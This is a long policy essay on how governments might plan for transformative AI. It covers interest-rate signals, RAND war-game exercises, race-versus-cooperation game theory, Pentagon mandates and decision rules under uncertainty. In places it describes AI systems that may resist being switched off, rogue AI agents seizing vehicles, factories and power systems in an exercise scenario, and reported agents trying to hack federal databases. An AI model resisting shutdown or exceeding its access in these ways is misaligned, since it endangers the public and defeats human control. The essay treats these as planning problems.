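Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, may indicate how likely investors think transformative AI is. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that these rates should rise if investors expect it.

Someone who expects to be five times richer in ten years has little reason to save at 2 percent. She would sooner borrow and spend some of the money now. If most people felt the same way, borrowers would outnumber lenders until interest rates rose. People who thought AI was likely to kill them would also see little point in saving. So both the hope of explosive growth and the fear of extinction should push rates up. Economists often write the relationship roughly as

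real interest rate = impatience + (expected growth × how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer) + yearly chance of catastrophe

The British Treasury's discount rate, which includes both expected growth and an allowance for catastrophe, follows the same reasoning.

Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that current interest rates provide limited evidence that investors expect extremely rapid growth soon. Interest rates are attractive evidence for a planner because investors lose money when they are wrong, whereas survey respondents usually don't.

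But the test can't detect a small chance of transformative AI. Suppose investors think the economy has a 95 percent chance of growing by 2 percent a year for the next ten years and a 5 percent chance of growing by 18 percent. Assume that their spending grows with the economy, and that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The economy would be 1.22 times as large after ten years in the first case and 5.23 times as large in the second. Leaving out impatience, a dollar in ten years' time is worth

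0.95 / 1.22 + 0.05 / 5.23 = 0.79 dollars today

If investors thought explosive growth within ten years had a 5 percent chance, the interest rate would be 2.4 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent if they ruled it out. A difference of 0.4 points could easily go unnoticed amid the effects of ordinary economic news. If they thought the chance was 50 percent, the rate would be about 7.1 percent, which would be obvious. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth within ten years, but they do not rule out a 5 percent chance, which would be enough to matter for many of a planner's decisions.

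Low rates may also have other explanations. Dynan and colleagues point out that an AI boom could attract foreign money, which would hold US rates down. The test also assumes that people expect to share in the growth. In their fourth scenario, all the extra income goes to capital owners in the top fifth, who tend to save a lot. Everyone else might save more too, for fear of losing their jobs. AI could then transform the economy without the rise in rates that the argument predicts. High rates could also be misread, since heavy borrowing to build data centres could raise them even if the investment failed.

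Investors could also be wrong. A trader who thinks the market has overlooked AI can bet on higher interest rates, but she may lose money for years before others agree with her. If she expects human extinction, she has no reason to make the bet, because she wouldn't live to spend the winnings. Interest rates may then mostly reflect the views of people who have not thought much about AI.

For governments, the argument matters even if the test is unreliable. Interest rates could rise as soon as investors expect faster growth, but tax revenue would rise only once the growth arrived. US federal debt is about the size of the economy, so a 2-percentage-point rise in rates would eventually cost about 2 percent of GDP a year as the government refinanced old debt. CBO could usefully model a future in which interest costs rise several years before revenue does.

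### Findings that don't need odds

Some of these results are useful even without knowing which scenario will happen. Federal debt is higher in 2056 than today in all four of Dynan and colleagues' main scenarios, so Congress should not count on AI to fix the budget. Tax systems that depend on wages are vulnerable in the fourth of those scenarios and in the IMF's. Better data on lending to AI companies would help whether the boom continues or ends.

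Agreement between the exercises is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people contributed to several of them. Anton Korinek, the lead author of the Anthropic paper, also helped organise the IMF workshop. Even a policy that works in every scenario has been tested only against the futures that somebody chose to include. Dynan and colleagues left out explosive growth, and the IMF left out slow progress in AI.

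Choosing between policies that suit different scenarios is harder. Suppose Congress has $10 billion and can spend it on either wage insurance or shares for a public fund that would give citizens part of AI's profits. Wage insurance does the most good if people lose their jobs and find worse ones, while the fund helps most if jobs disappear permanently and owners of capital get all the gains. Dynan and colleagues describe both futures carefully but give Congress no way to weigh one against the other.

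Congress could not assign probabilities to the four fiscal scenarios using only the 14 percent chance of rapid AI progress that economists gave in the Chicago Fed working paper. That figure is about what AI can do in 2030, while the scenarios describe who gains and who loses over 30 years. Rapid progress could lead to any of the four, so Congress would also need the probability of each scenario given rapid progress, which the survey did not cover.

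## How national security planners prepare for transformative AI

Military planners often have to work without agreed probabilities. They write contingency plans, which set out what an organisation will do if a particular event happens. An event deserves a plan even if it is unlikely, as long as it is plausible, its consequences would be serious and the government isn't ready for it.

Jim Mitre, who runs RAND's division for global risks, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI is plausible and that its consequences would be so profound that the government should plan for it (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). He gave no date. When an interviewer for RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) asked him for the most plausible course for AI over the next five years, he said he didn't know.

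A low standard for likelihood makes sense for plans because they are cheap to write. If a plan takes $5 million of staff time and would prevent $5 billion of damage if the event happened, it is worth writing when the chance of the event is above 0.1 percent. Calling an event "plausible" means little more than that its chance is above that level. Equipment can require a much higher likelihood. If backup systems for the power grid cost $10 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage, the chance has to be above 10 percent, and people with different views about AI will disagree about whether to buy them.

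In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that governments usually see the underlying trends but fail to plan for the hardest form they could take. The attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned a president's foreign policy, although officials knew about the forces behind them. The examples are fair, but Chorev and Predd chose them because the events happened. Officials in 2000 also worried about many things that never happened, and including those would make planning for the worst look like it requires more resources.

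### What the nuclear planners got right and wrong

This way of thinking owes a lot to RAND's early work on nuclear war, which also had no useful precedent. Alain Enthoven, a former RAND economist working at the Pentagon, reportedly told a general that the two of them had fought the same number of nuclear wars.

In the early 1950s a RAND team led by Albert Wohlstetter studied where the US should keep its bombers. The team assumed a Soviet surprise attack, without estimating how likely one was, and found that it could destroy much of the force at its overseas bases before the bombers took off. The team recommended keeping the bombers in the US and using the foreign bases mainly for refuelling. This was good advice whether or not an attack was likely, because bombers that could survive an attack also gave the Soviet Union less reason to launch one.

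Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, applied the same approach to nuclear war itself. In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, he argued that people avoided the subject because it was horrible, and that this left them unprepared. One of his tables listed outcomes ranging from 2 million American deaths, with economic recovery in a year, to 160 million deaths, with recovery in a century. Kahn wanted the government to see that these outcomes were different and to pay for shelters that might lead to a better one.

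Cold War planners made at least three mistakes that matter for AI. One was overestimating the enemy's forces. In the late 1950s, many American planners expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In September 1961, US intelligence estimated from satellite photographs that it had 25 or fewer. The US later deployed about 1,000 missiles of a single type, which gave Soviet planners a worst case to prepare for as well.

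Kahn considered blast, radiation and economic collapse, but his table also left out the possibility that smoke from burning cities could darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Scientists did not propose this until 1983, and they still disagree about how severe the effect would be. If the hypothesis is even partly right, some of Kahn's recovery times are far too short. The omission could matter more than the differences between the futures he compared so precisely.

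The third mistake was to expect too much control. Kahn later described a ladder of 44 steps from a diplomatic dispute to all-out nuclear war, on which leaders could choose to climb, stop or go back. But leaders can't choose sensibly unless they know which step they are on, and they may not know. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Navy dropped signalling charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

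After the Cold War, another RAND analyst, Paul Davis, argued that security analysis should rely less on forecasts. The Pentagon was designing its forces around one or two specified wars, such as a second Iraqi invasion of Kuwait. Davis thought planners should vary the enemy, the allies, the warning time and the tactics to find out where a given force would fail. The analyst can then help a minister choose between forces without predicting which war will come. RAND researchers turned a similar idea into a formal procedure called robust decision making. For AI, this approach means spending less time predicting whether China will have AGI by 2030 and more time working out which military networks would still function if it did.

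### Five problems whose remedies conflict

Mitre and his colleague Joel Predd divide the dangers of AGI into five problems. They call one "wonder weapons", meaning a sudden capability that gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is a cyber attack so thorough that the victim can't retaliate. He asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans.

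"Systemic shifts" are slower. AGI might favour large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones, or finding enemy forces over hiding one's own. Military history suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it, so the country that builds AGI may not gain the most. "Empowered nonexperts" are people who could make a dangerous virus or cyber weapon with an AI system explaining each step. "Artificial entities" are AI systems that act on their own and may resist being switched off. The last problem is "instability". A race for AGI could start a war even if AGI never arrives, because a government might attack if it believes its rival is about to win.

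A remedy for one problem can worsen another. Some Americans want a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. RAND explains that this makes sense if the aim is to get a wonder weapon first, but it might push China to race and increase instability. Others want a moratorium until developers know how to control AGI. That would address the risk of AI systems acting outside human control, but if China doesn't stop, it may get the wonder weapon first. Publishing the models for anyone to download would help allied armies adopt them, but it would also help terrorists use them.

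Mitre advises against optimising for any one problem. This is a useful check on a strategy, but planners still have to judge which problem is worst, because a policy that does moderately well on all five could fail badly if loss of control turns out to be the one that matters. Mitre's more specific suggestions avoid most of the conflicts. He wants officials to follow the technology closely, give cyber operators the newest models to experiment with, and have plans ready in case people lose control of an AI system or China gets ahead unexpectedly.

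### The Day After exercises

RAND has been rehearsing such emergencies with a role-play format called "The Day After", which it first used in the early 1990s to study the spread of nuclear weapons. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a later version, in which senior officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through an imaginary attack on information systems during a regional conflict.

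In the AGI version of the exercise, ten to sixteen people play the US president's senior security advisers for two hours, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The participants hear about a crisis, discuss what it means and recommend a response. They then learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse, and repeat the process. Each crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. Notetakers record which questions the participants argue about, and which capabilities and ready-made plans they wish they had.

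Rich Girven of RAND says that by late 2025 his team had run 52 of these exercises over about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. The exercises averaged about 13 people each. Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six of the exercises. The participants first learn from US intelligence that China's Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for help.

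Participants often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about how to deal with China. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's, while those more worried about safety would give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Some wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures altogether, because they thought whoever got AGI first would keep the advantage.

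The participants could not tell whether China's timetable was realistic or the American company's claim was true, and they wanted a government team that could find out quickly. They also had no shared definition of AGI, and how much time they thought they had depended on which definition they used. The exercise lets people discuss a crisis without first agreeing that it is likely, but disputes about likelihood returned as soon as the participants had to choose a response. Whether to race depends on how likely the first mover is to gain a lasting advantage and how likely racing is to end in disaster.

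### The robot insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four exercises about a cyber attack. In the scenario, unknown attackers have taken over self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the US, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later, the participants learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

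During the first half, the participants' advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks everywhere, fast | Necessary partner |

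The president could not easily mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking it to help shut down the world's networks. Every group therefore wanted a faster way to trace an attack. Participants also looked for measures that would make sense no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centres the attackers might have reached and better protecting power systems and military communications.

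Most of what the participants wanted does not exist. They didn't know which machines were vulnerable, whether the government could switch off only those, or which companies it would have to call. Some proposed building physical shutdown switches into robots and vehicles, in case the attackers controlled the software. Many of the engineers who could analyse a rogue AI system work for private companies, so the government would need a way to borrow them. In the second half, participants wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China that was already in place. One group pointed out that its instructions might not get through, because the agents had probably compromised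 the telephone and data networks.

Two of the groups could not agree on what the public should do. Some participants thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that people would smash equipment the country needed to recover.

The plans on this list are much cheaper than the equipment. Officials could write rules for contacting robot makers, or draft a message to the public, using only some staff time. Backup systems for the country's food supply would cost far more, and the exercises don't help officials decide whether those systems are worth the money.

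*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants on a third scenario. In it, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or go after the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was a more ordinary measure, better biological surveillance and early warning. This would also help against a natural pandemic, so it is easy to defend to someone who doubts the scenario.

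### What role-play can and cannot show

Role-play exercises are good at finding gaps in preparation. Participants don't need a theory of AGI to notice that there is no list of companies to call, and an official who has spent two hours looking for such a list may start one back at work. The exercises also show which facts a decision depends on, so the government can arrange to collect them in advance.

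Scenario exercises are poor evidence of how often something will happen or how well a remedy would work. Smith and colleagues deliberately wrote a scenario about losing control of AI, including hijacked machines, so it is not surprising that all four groups wanted a way to switch machines off. Their agreement reflects the scenario as well as the country's needs. A shutdown switch might fail or give hackers a new target, and participants in two groups worried about its effect on security and civil rights.

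Of the 50 participants in these four exercises, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, 15 of them junior, and 17 were current or former government officials, most of them in one session. Smith and colleagues wanted a variety of backgrounds, which helps to produce ideas but makes the exercises a weaker guide to what a real cabinet would do. Nobody played China, so the exercises can't show how China would respond to a blockade or an offer of help.

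A two-hour session set in the near future also excludes the slow changes that Mitre calls systemic shifts, such as an army losing its advantage over ten years without the president's advisers ever having to meet about it.

Smith and colleagues propose a better test. They plan to rerun the same crisis, give participants some of the capabilities they lacked, such as a quick way to trace the attack, and see whether they do better. This would be closer to an experiment, though the result would still depend on how the designers imagine those capabilities working.

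The scenario has at least become harder to dismiss as implausible since spring 2025. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that AI agents have gone rogue and tried to hack into federal databases, though those incidents were tiny compared with the one in the exercise.

### Riding out the race

Each contingency plan covers one event, so planners also need a strategy for what a country should do while nobody knows which event is coming. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose one in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The name comes from nuclear planning, where a force that can "ride out" an attack can absorb it and still respond. They want the US to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals produce. The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow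 it down. They reason that if a first strike with AI would not succeed, neither side has much reason to launch or fear one.

Like Wohlstetter's bomber bases, this would be useful for many possible arrival dates. It may also have commercial value. A separate RAND paper suggests that if AI accidents become common, companies and countries that can recover from them quickly may gain an advantage.

Frelinger and Mueller's strategy could fail if AGI produced a wonder weapon. Wohlstetter could work out how to protect parked bombers because he knew what a nuclear explosion would do to them. Nobody knows what an AGI's best attack would look like, so nobody can be sure of surviving it. If being first brings a decisive and lasting advantage, a country that has concentrated on resilience may find that its preparations are not enough. The strategy relies on James Fearon's argument that nuclear-armed states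 would remain very hard to disarm, so an advantage that complete may not exist.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a rival proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power would refrain from trying to dominate the world through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. This requires governments to recognise a dangerous project early and agree roughly on what counts as one. The participants in Two Moonshots could not agree on whether an American company had built AGI, even though the company was asking for their help. A government with worse information about a foreign laboratory might attack too late, or attack a project that was no threat.

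In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. This would remove the danger of a mistaken attack, but countries have little reason to trust promises of restraint that nobody can check, and inspecting software is much harder than counting missiles. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the US to avoid both unmanaged competition and unrealistic cooperation. It recommends diplomatic channels with China alongside measures to keep American technology out of China's AI industry. It also wants the government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop a Chinese project. Holding such an exercise before threatening to intervene is sensible.

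### No-regret steps

In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) argue that most American plans focus on keeping a lead in AI technology and give too little attention to the rest of the country. They compare AI to an industrial revolution whose benefits go to the societies that apply it best, and they expect the transformation to take longer than some enthusiasts claim. They survey existing AI strategies and set out six archetypes, or pure types of strategy, to clarify the government's choices. They end with several "no-regret" steps that could be the foundation of any of the six.

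This approach is appealing because officials can start before choosing an archetype. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) looked for similar steps at a meeting with researchers and policymakers, including the Democratic congressmen Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable AI could threaten security and the economy, even though the dates are uncertain and people dispute what AGI means. They saw the danger as growing with the systems' abilities rather than starting when someone announces AGI.

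"No-regret" can mean different things. Dean Ball uses it for measures worth having whether or not transformative AI arrives. In the Robot Insurgency exercises, it meant measures that are right whoever is behind the attack. Isolating a large data centre fits the second meaning, but would be an expensive mistake if there were no attack. Planners told that a measure is "no-regret" should find out which uncertainty the term refers to.

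The strongest objection to these steps is that they delay the decision that matters. Suppose one strategy requires the US to build AGI first and another requires an agreement with China not to hurry. Better-informed officials would help with both. But the government can't recover two years spent informing officials, and if AGI is close, it will have decided by default whether to race.

### Cooperation under lasting uncertainty

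Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that lasting uncertainty favours cooperation. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he also pointed out that if AI can greatly increase the world's wealth, a country can gain far more from that growth than from taking a rival's share.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two points work together. Two countries each have a wealth of 1, and AI would increase their total from 2 to 20. If they share the gains equally, each ends up with 10. If they race, the winner ends up with 19 and the loser stays at 1. Suppose each doubling of wealth is worth one point to a country, because extra money matters less to the rich. Then sharing is worth 3.3 points to each country, winning is worth 4.2, and losing is worth 0.

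A country with an even chance of winning can expect 2.1 points from a race, much less than the 3.3 from sharing. It would need to be more than 78 percent sure of winning to prefer the race, and neither country can be that sure while it can't tell who is ahead. Sharing depends on this uncertainty lasting, because a country that discovers it has a large lead no longer has a reason to share.

Cooperation might still fail with these same payoffs. If one country keeps to the agreement while the other secretly races and wins, the cheat gets 4.2 points instead of 3.3. If the other country is racing, a country gets 2.1 points by racing too and nothing by holding back. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer sharing to a race. Uncertainty about who is winning doesn't reduce this problem, but uncertainty about what the other side is doing makes it worse and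 causes the instability that Mitre describes.

Shared danger can change the result. Suppose that any race, even by one country, has some chance of a disaster that leaves both with no points. If that chance is above 22 percent, secretly racing is worth less than 3.3 points, and a country that expects the other to cooperate will cooperate too. The threshold would be lower if the disaster were worse than losing. Root (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, using a series of formal games in which risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, can create conditions for cooperation to stop AGI from spreading. But both governments must believe in the danger, and a country that expects the other to race anyway will still race.

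*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) treats a stable relationship between the competing powers as a precondition for learning to live with AI. Much of the US government starts from the opposite position. In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, rejected calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Some of those calls also proposed an international agreement. Drexler argues for such an agreement, and the numbers above would not support slowing down alone.

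### What the US government has ordered

Congress has told the Pentagon to plan for AGI. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services.

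The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and controlling AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that approach or reach AGI. It must study how the technology might develop over several time horizons, what America's adversaries might do with it, and how to defend against them. It must also propose ways for people to override AI systems and estimate the money, staff and infrastructure that the Pentagon will need. Its report, which will have a public version, is due on 31 January 2027, and the committee ends on 31 December 2027. Congress did not ask the committee to estimate the probability of AGI. Congress also didn't define AGI, as Lawfare notes, so the committee will have to choose a definition, which participants in RAND's exercises disagreed about.

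It is less clear that the committee is doing this work. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public evidence by 30 June that the Pentagon had set it up or held a meeting, although the law doesn't require an announcement. The committee has no staff or budget of its own. It has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before reporting. Its members are among the busiest people in the Pentagon and may leave the work to subordinates, who could write a report that meets the legal requirements but avoids the difficult disagreements.

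Some pressure has come from Congress, where Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March 2026 for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) reports that Banks wanted the committee to identify the most influential people in Chinese AI, study China's security practices and investigate what sabotage of an advanced model might look like. These questions are useful, but they are all about China, and the law also covers loss of human control.

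The Pentagon's own priorities may also get in the way. In January Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Part of the steering committee's job is to find out whether that is true. Another section of the act requires a standard way to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems, but not until June 2027, and the assessments are not due until January 2028. The requirement excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research, which Basumallik and colleagues point out could include some of the most powerful ones.

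The White House has since started a broader effort. On 4 October 2026 President Trump named the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cyber security, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation. If the 120 days began with the announcement, that report is due one day after the steering committee's. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, belongs to both groups because of his posts, so they could share their work.

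The new group is considering some of the measures the exercises found missing. Its charter reportedly raises the possibility of legally requiring AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, said it was also looking for ways to check companies' safety claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Democrats in Congress doubt that a task force can do much without a law behind it.

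### Allied governments

Plans from American allies are mostly proposals or civil documents so far. Britain's nearest equivalent is a set of AI scenarios from the Government Office for Science. One includes a loss of control, but the office wrote them for government departments in general, not the armed forces. Australia's ten-year defence programme funds AI as a technology to acquire.

A workshop in Canada on security scenarios concluded that governments must prepare for the full range of ways AI could develop, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Its report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, does not necessarily reflect the views of every participant or participating organisation. Preparing for the full range goes further than contingency planning. A government with limited staff can't prepare equally for all of these futures, so it will have to decide which to plan for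 and which to buy equipment for.

*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) recommends that the European Union commission an official report on preparing for AGI, ideally within six months, and present it to the heads of government at a special meeting. It urges speed because AGI may be near. The deadline is reasonable given the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, because a report costs little more to produce early than late, while the equipment and laws that follow it can take years.

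## Choosing without probabilities

Commissioning a report on AGI is an easy decision because it costs little, but governments also have to choose between expensive policies that would each be right in some futures and wrong in others. A planner who can't say how likely those futures are needs a decision rule that works without probabilities, and economists and statisticians have devised several.

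Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that all of these rules start the same way. The planner lists her options and the possible states of the world, and judges how good each option's result would be in each state. She discards any option that is worse than some other option in at least one state and better in none. If several options remain, there are reasonable ways to choose between them, but no single best way.

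### One decision, four rules

Suppose a government can wait, build capacity or restrict. Building capacity means paying for secure networks, testing laboratories and trained staff, which would limit the damage if AI proved dangerous. Restricting means banning companies from developing systems above a certain power. The numbers below are invented and measure how well the country does.

| | Slow AI | Fast and benign AI | Fast and dangerous AI |
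|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 10 | −100 |
| Build capacity | 8 | 8 | −40 |
| Restrict | 0 | −30 | −10 |

Building capacity scores 2 points lower than waiting if AI is slow or benign, and 60 points higher if it is dangerous. Restricting does the most harm if AI is benign, because the country gives up the benefits. Each option is better than each of the others in at least one state, so the planner can't rule any out.

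Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −100 for waiting, −40 for building and −30 for restricting, so the planner restricts. Maximax means choosing the option with the best possible outcome, and under it she waits.

Leonard Savage thought maximin too pessimistic and in 1951 proposed minimax regret. An option's regret in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state, and the rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. If AI is dangerous, restricting is best and gives −10, while building gives −40, a regret of 30. Building's regret is 2 in the other two states. The largest regret from restricting is 40, because a government that restricts benign AI gets −30 when it could have had 10.

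Under equal weighting, the planner treats every state as equally likely and picks the option with the highest average.

| | Worst result | Best result | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −100 | **10** | 90 | −26.7 |
| Build capacity | −40 | 8 | **30** | **−8** |
| Restrict | **−30** | 0 | 40 | −13.3 |

The four rules between them recommend all three policies, although the facts are the same each time.

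A planner with even a rough probability may not need any of them. If p is the chance that AI is fast and dangerous, waiting gives 10 − 110p on average and building gives 8 − 48p. Waiting is better than building only if p is below about 3.2 percent. Building is better than restricting whenever p is below 21 percent, however the remaining probability is split between slow and benign AI. By ordinary break-even analysis, a planner who is sure that p is between 4 and 20 percent should build.

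The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between maximin and maximax, also in 1951. The planner gives some weight to each option's best result and the rest to its worst. In this example she restricts if the weight on the best result is below 56 percent, builds if it is between 56 and 97 percent, and waits if it is above 97 percent. *Uncertainty*, by the legal scholar Daniel Farber (2012), proposes an "α-precautionary principle" for regulators, also a middle ground, and finds that it recommends more caution about climate change than about nanotechnology. The difficulty with Hurwicz's weight is that it expresses the planner's optimism, so two officials who agree on every fact can choose different weights, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

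### Using a range of probabilities

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives a rule for people who have a set of probabilities but can't choose one of them. For each option, the planner works out the average result under every probability in the set and notes the lowest. She then picks the option whose lowest average is highest. The cautious bettor in Ellsberg's urn example chose this way.

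Suppose she thinks the chance of dangerous AI is between 1 and 20 percent and has no view on how the rest divides. Waiting and building both do worst when the chance is 20 percent:

wait: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12

build: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−40) = −1.6

Restricting does worst when the chance of danger is 1 percent and AI is otherwise certain to be fast and benign:

restrict: 0.99 × (−30) + 0.01 × (−10) = −29.8

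She builds. If her range were 1 to 90 percent, the lowest averages would be −89, −35.2 and −29.8, and she would restrict. If the probabilities had no limits, each option's lowest average would be its worst outcome, so the rule would become maximin, while a single probability would reduce it to ordinary expected value.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares this with a stricter rule, under which one option beats another only if its average is at least as high under every probability in the set. With a range of 1 to 20 percent, the planner can reject restriction but can't choose between waiting and building, because waiting is better only below 3.2 percent. The paper calls choices that pass the strict test "objectively rational" and those based on the lowest average "subjectively rational". The distinction is useful to a government that has to justify its choice, because everyone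 who accepts the range, the payoffs and the use of averages should agree that restricting is worse than building, but some of them may not share the caution needed to prefer building to waiting.

### Changing the list of states

Now suppose somebody points out a fourth possibility, in which the country's own AI companies are careful and slightly ahead, and restricting them would hand the lead to a less careful rival. In this state waiting gives 0, building gives −5 and restricting gives −120.

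The worst outcomes are now −100 for waiting, −40 for building and −120 for restricting, so a planner using maximin switches from restricting to building. The first three columns are unchanged, and she has not learned how likely any state is. Her decision depends on whether someone thought of the fourth state and she agreed to include it.

In 2026, Anthropic used a similar possibility to justify rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models. The previous version committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI develops. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another reason for the change. Under the old policy, admitting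 that a model had reached a dangerous level would have triggered very burdensome measures, which gave the company an incentive not to admit it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument about rivals, since it would lose business by pausing, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Equal weighting has the same weakness as Alexander's 50 percent rule, because its answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. With the fourth state added, the planner still builds. But if she goes back to three states and divides "fast and dangerous" into loss of control and misuse by criminals, with the same payoffs in both, she has four equally weighted states, two of them dangerous. The averages become −45 for waiting, −16 for building and −12.5 for restricting, so she restricts. Maskin (1979) observes that many different lists of states could apply to the same world.

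In *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 study for RAND, the mathematician John Milnor compared rules of this kind by the principles they satisfy. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) uses similar principles to prove that every plausible rule depends on how the planner divides the states. The short proof works with numbers like those in the table.

1. AI will be either safe or dangerous. Policy A gives 10 if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous. Policy B gives −100 if it is safe and 10 if it is dangerous. A planner with no idea which is likelier should be indifferent between them.
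2. Divide "safe" into slow AI and fast, benign AI. Policy A now gives 10, 10 and −100, and policy B gives −100, −100 and 10. If dividing a state makes no difference, she is still indifferent.
3. Policy C gives 10, −100 and −100. These are B's results with the first and last swapped, so she should be indifferent between B and C, and therefore between A and C.
4. But A is as good as C in two states and 110 points better in the other, so she should prefer A.

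A rule can avoid the contradiction only by violating at least one of the steps. Equal weighting violates step 2. Maximin violates step 4, since A and C have the same worst outcome, and Hurwicz's compromise also violates step 4. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains Hurwicz's theorem that anyone who accepts the first three steps and a weaker version of the fourth must use a rule that depends only on the best and worst cases.

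Minimax regret also gives up step 4 in some cases. Another weakness is that adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose an official proposes a total ban on AI, with results of −60, −60 and 5. The ban's largest regret is 70, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But it raises the best available result under dangerous AI from −10 to 5, which increases the largest regret for building to 45. The largest regret for restricting stays at 40, so the choice switches from building to restricting.

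### The case for maximin

Despite these problems, some philosophers and lawyers think maximin is right for certain decisions. According to Sunstein, the philosopher John Rawls gave three conditions for using it: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, she cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes that nobody could accept.

Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, used these conditions to defend the precautionary principle in environmental policy. In his example, one choice gets you either $100 or a bullet, and the other gets you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, taking the first for an extra $50 would be foolhardy. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic.

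Sunstein is less enthusiastic. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but describes four situations in which it is attractive:

- the worst cases are very bad and not improbable;
- they are very improbable, but so bad that preventing them is still worth the cost on average;
- the probabilities have a fat tail;
- regulators face Knightian uncertainty.

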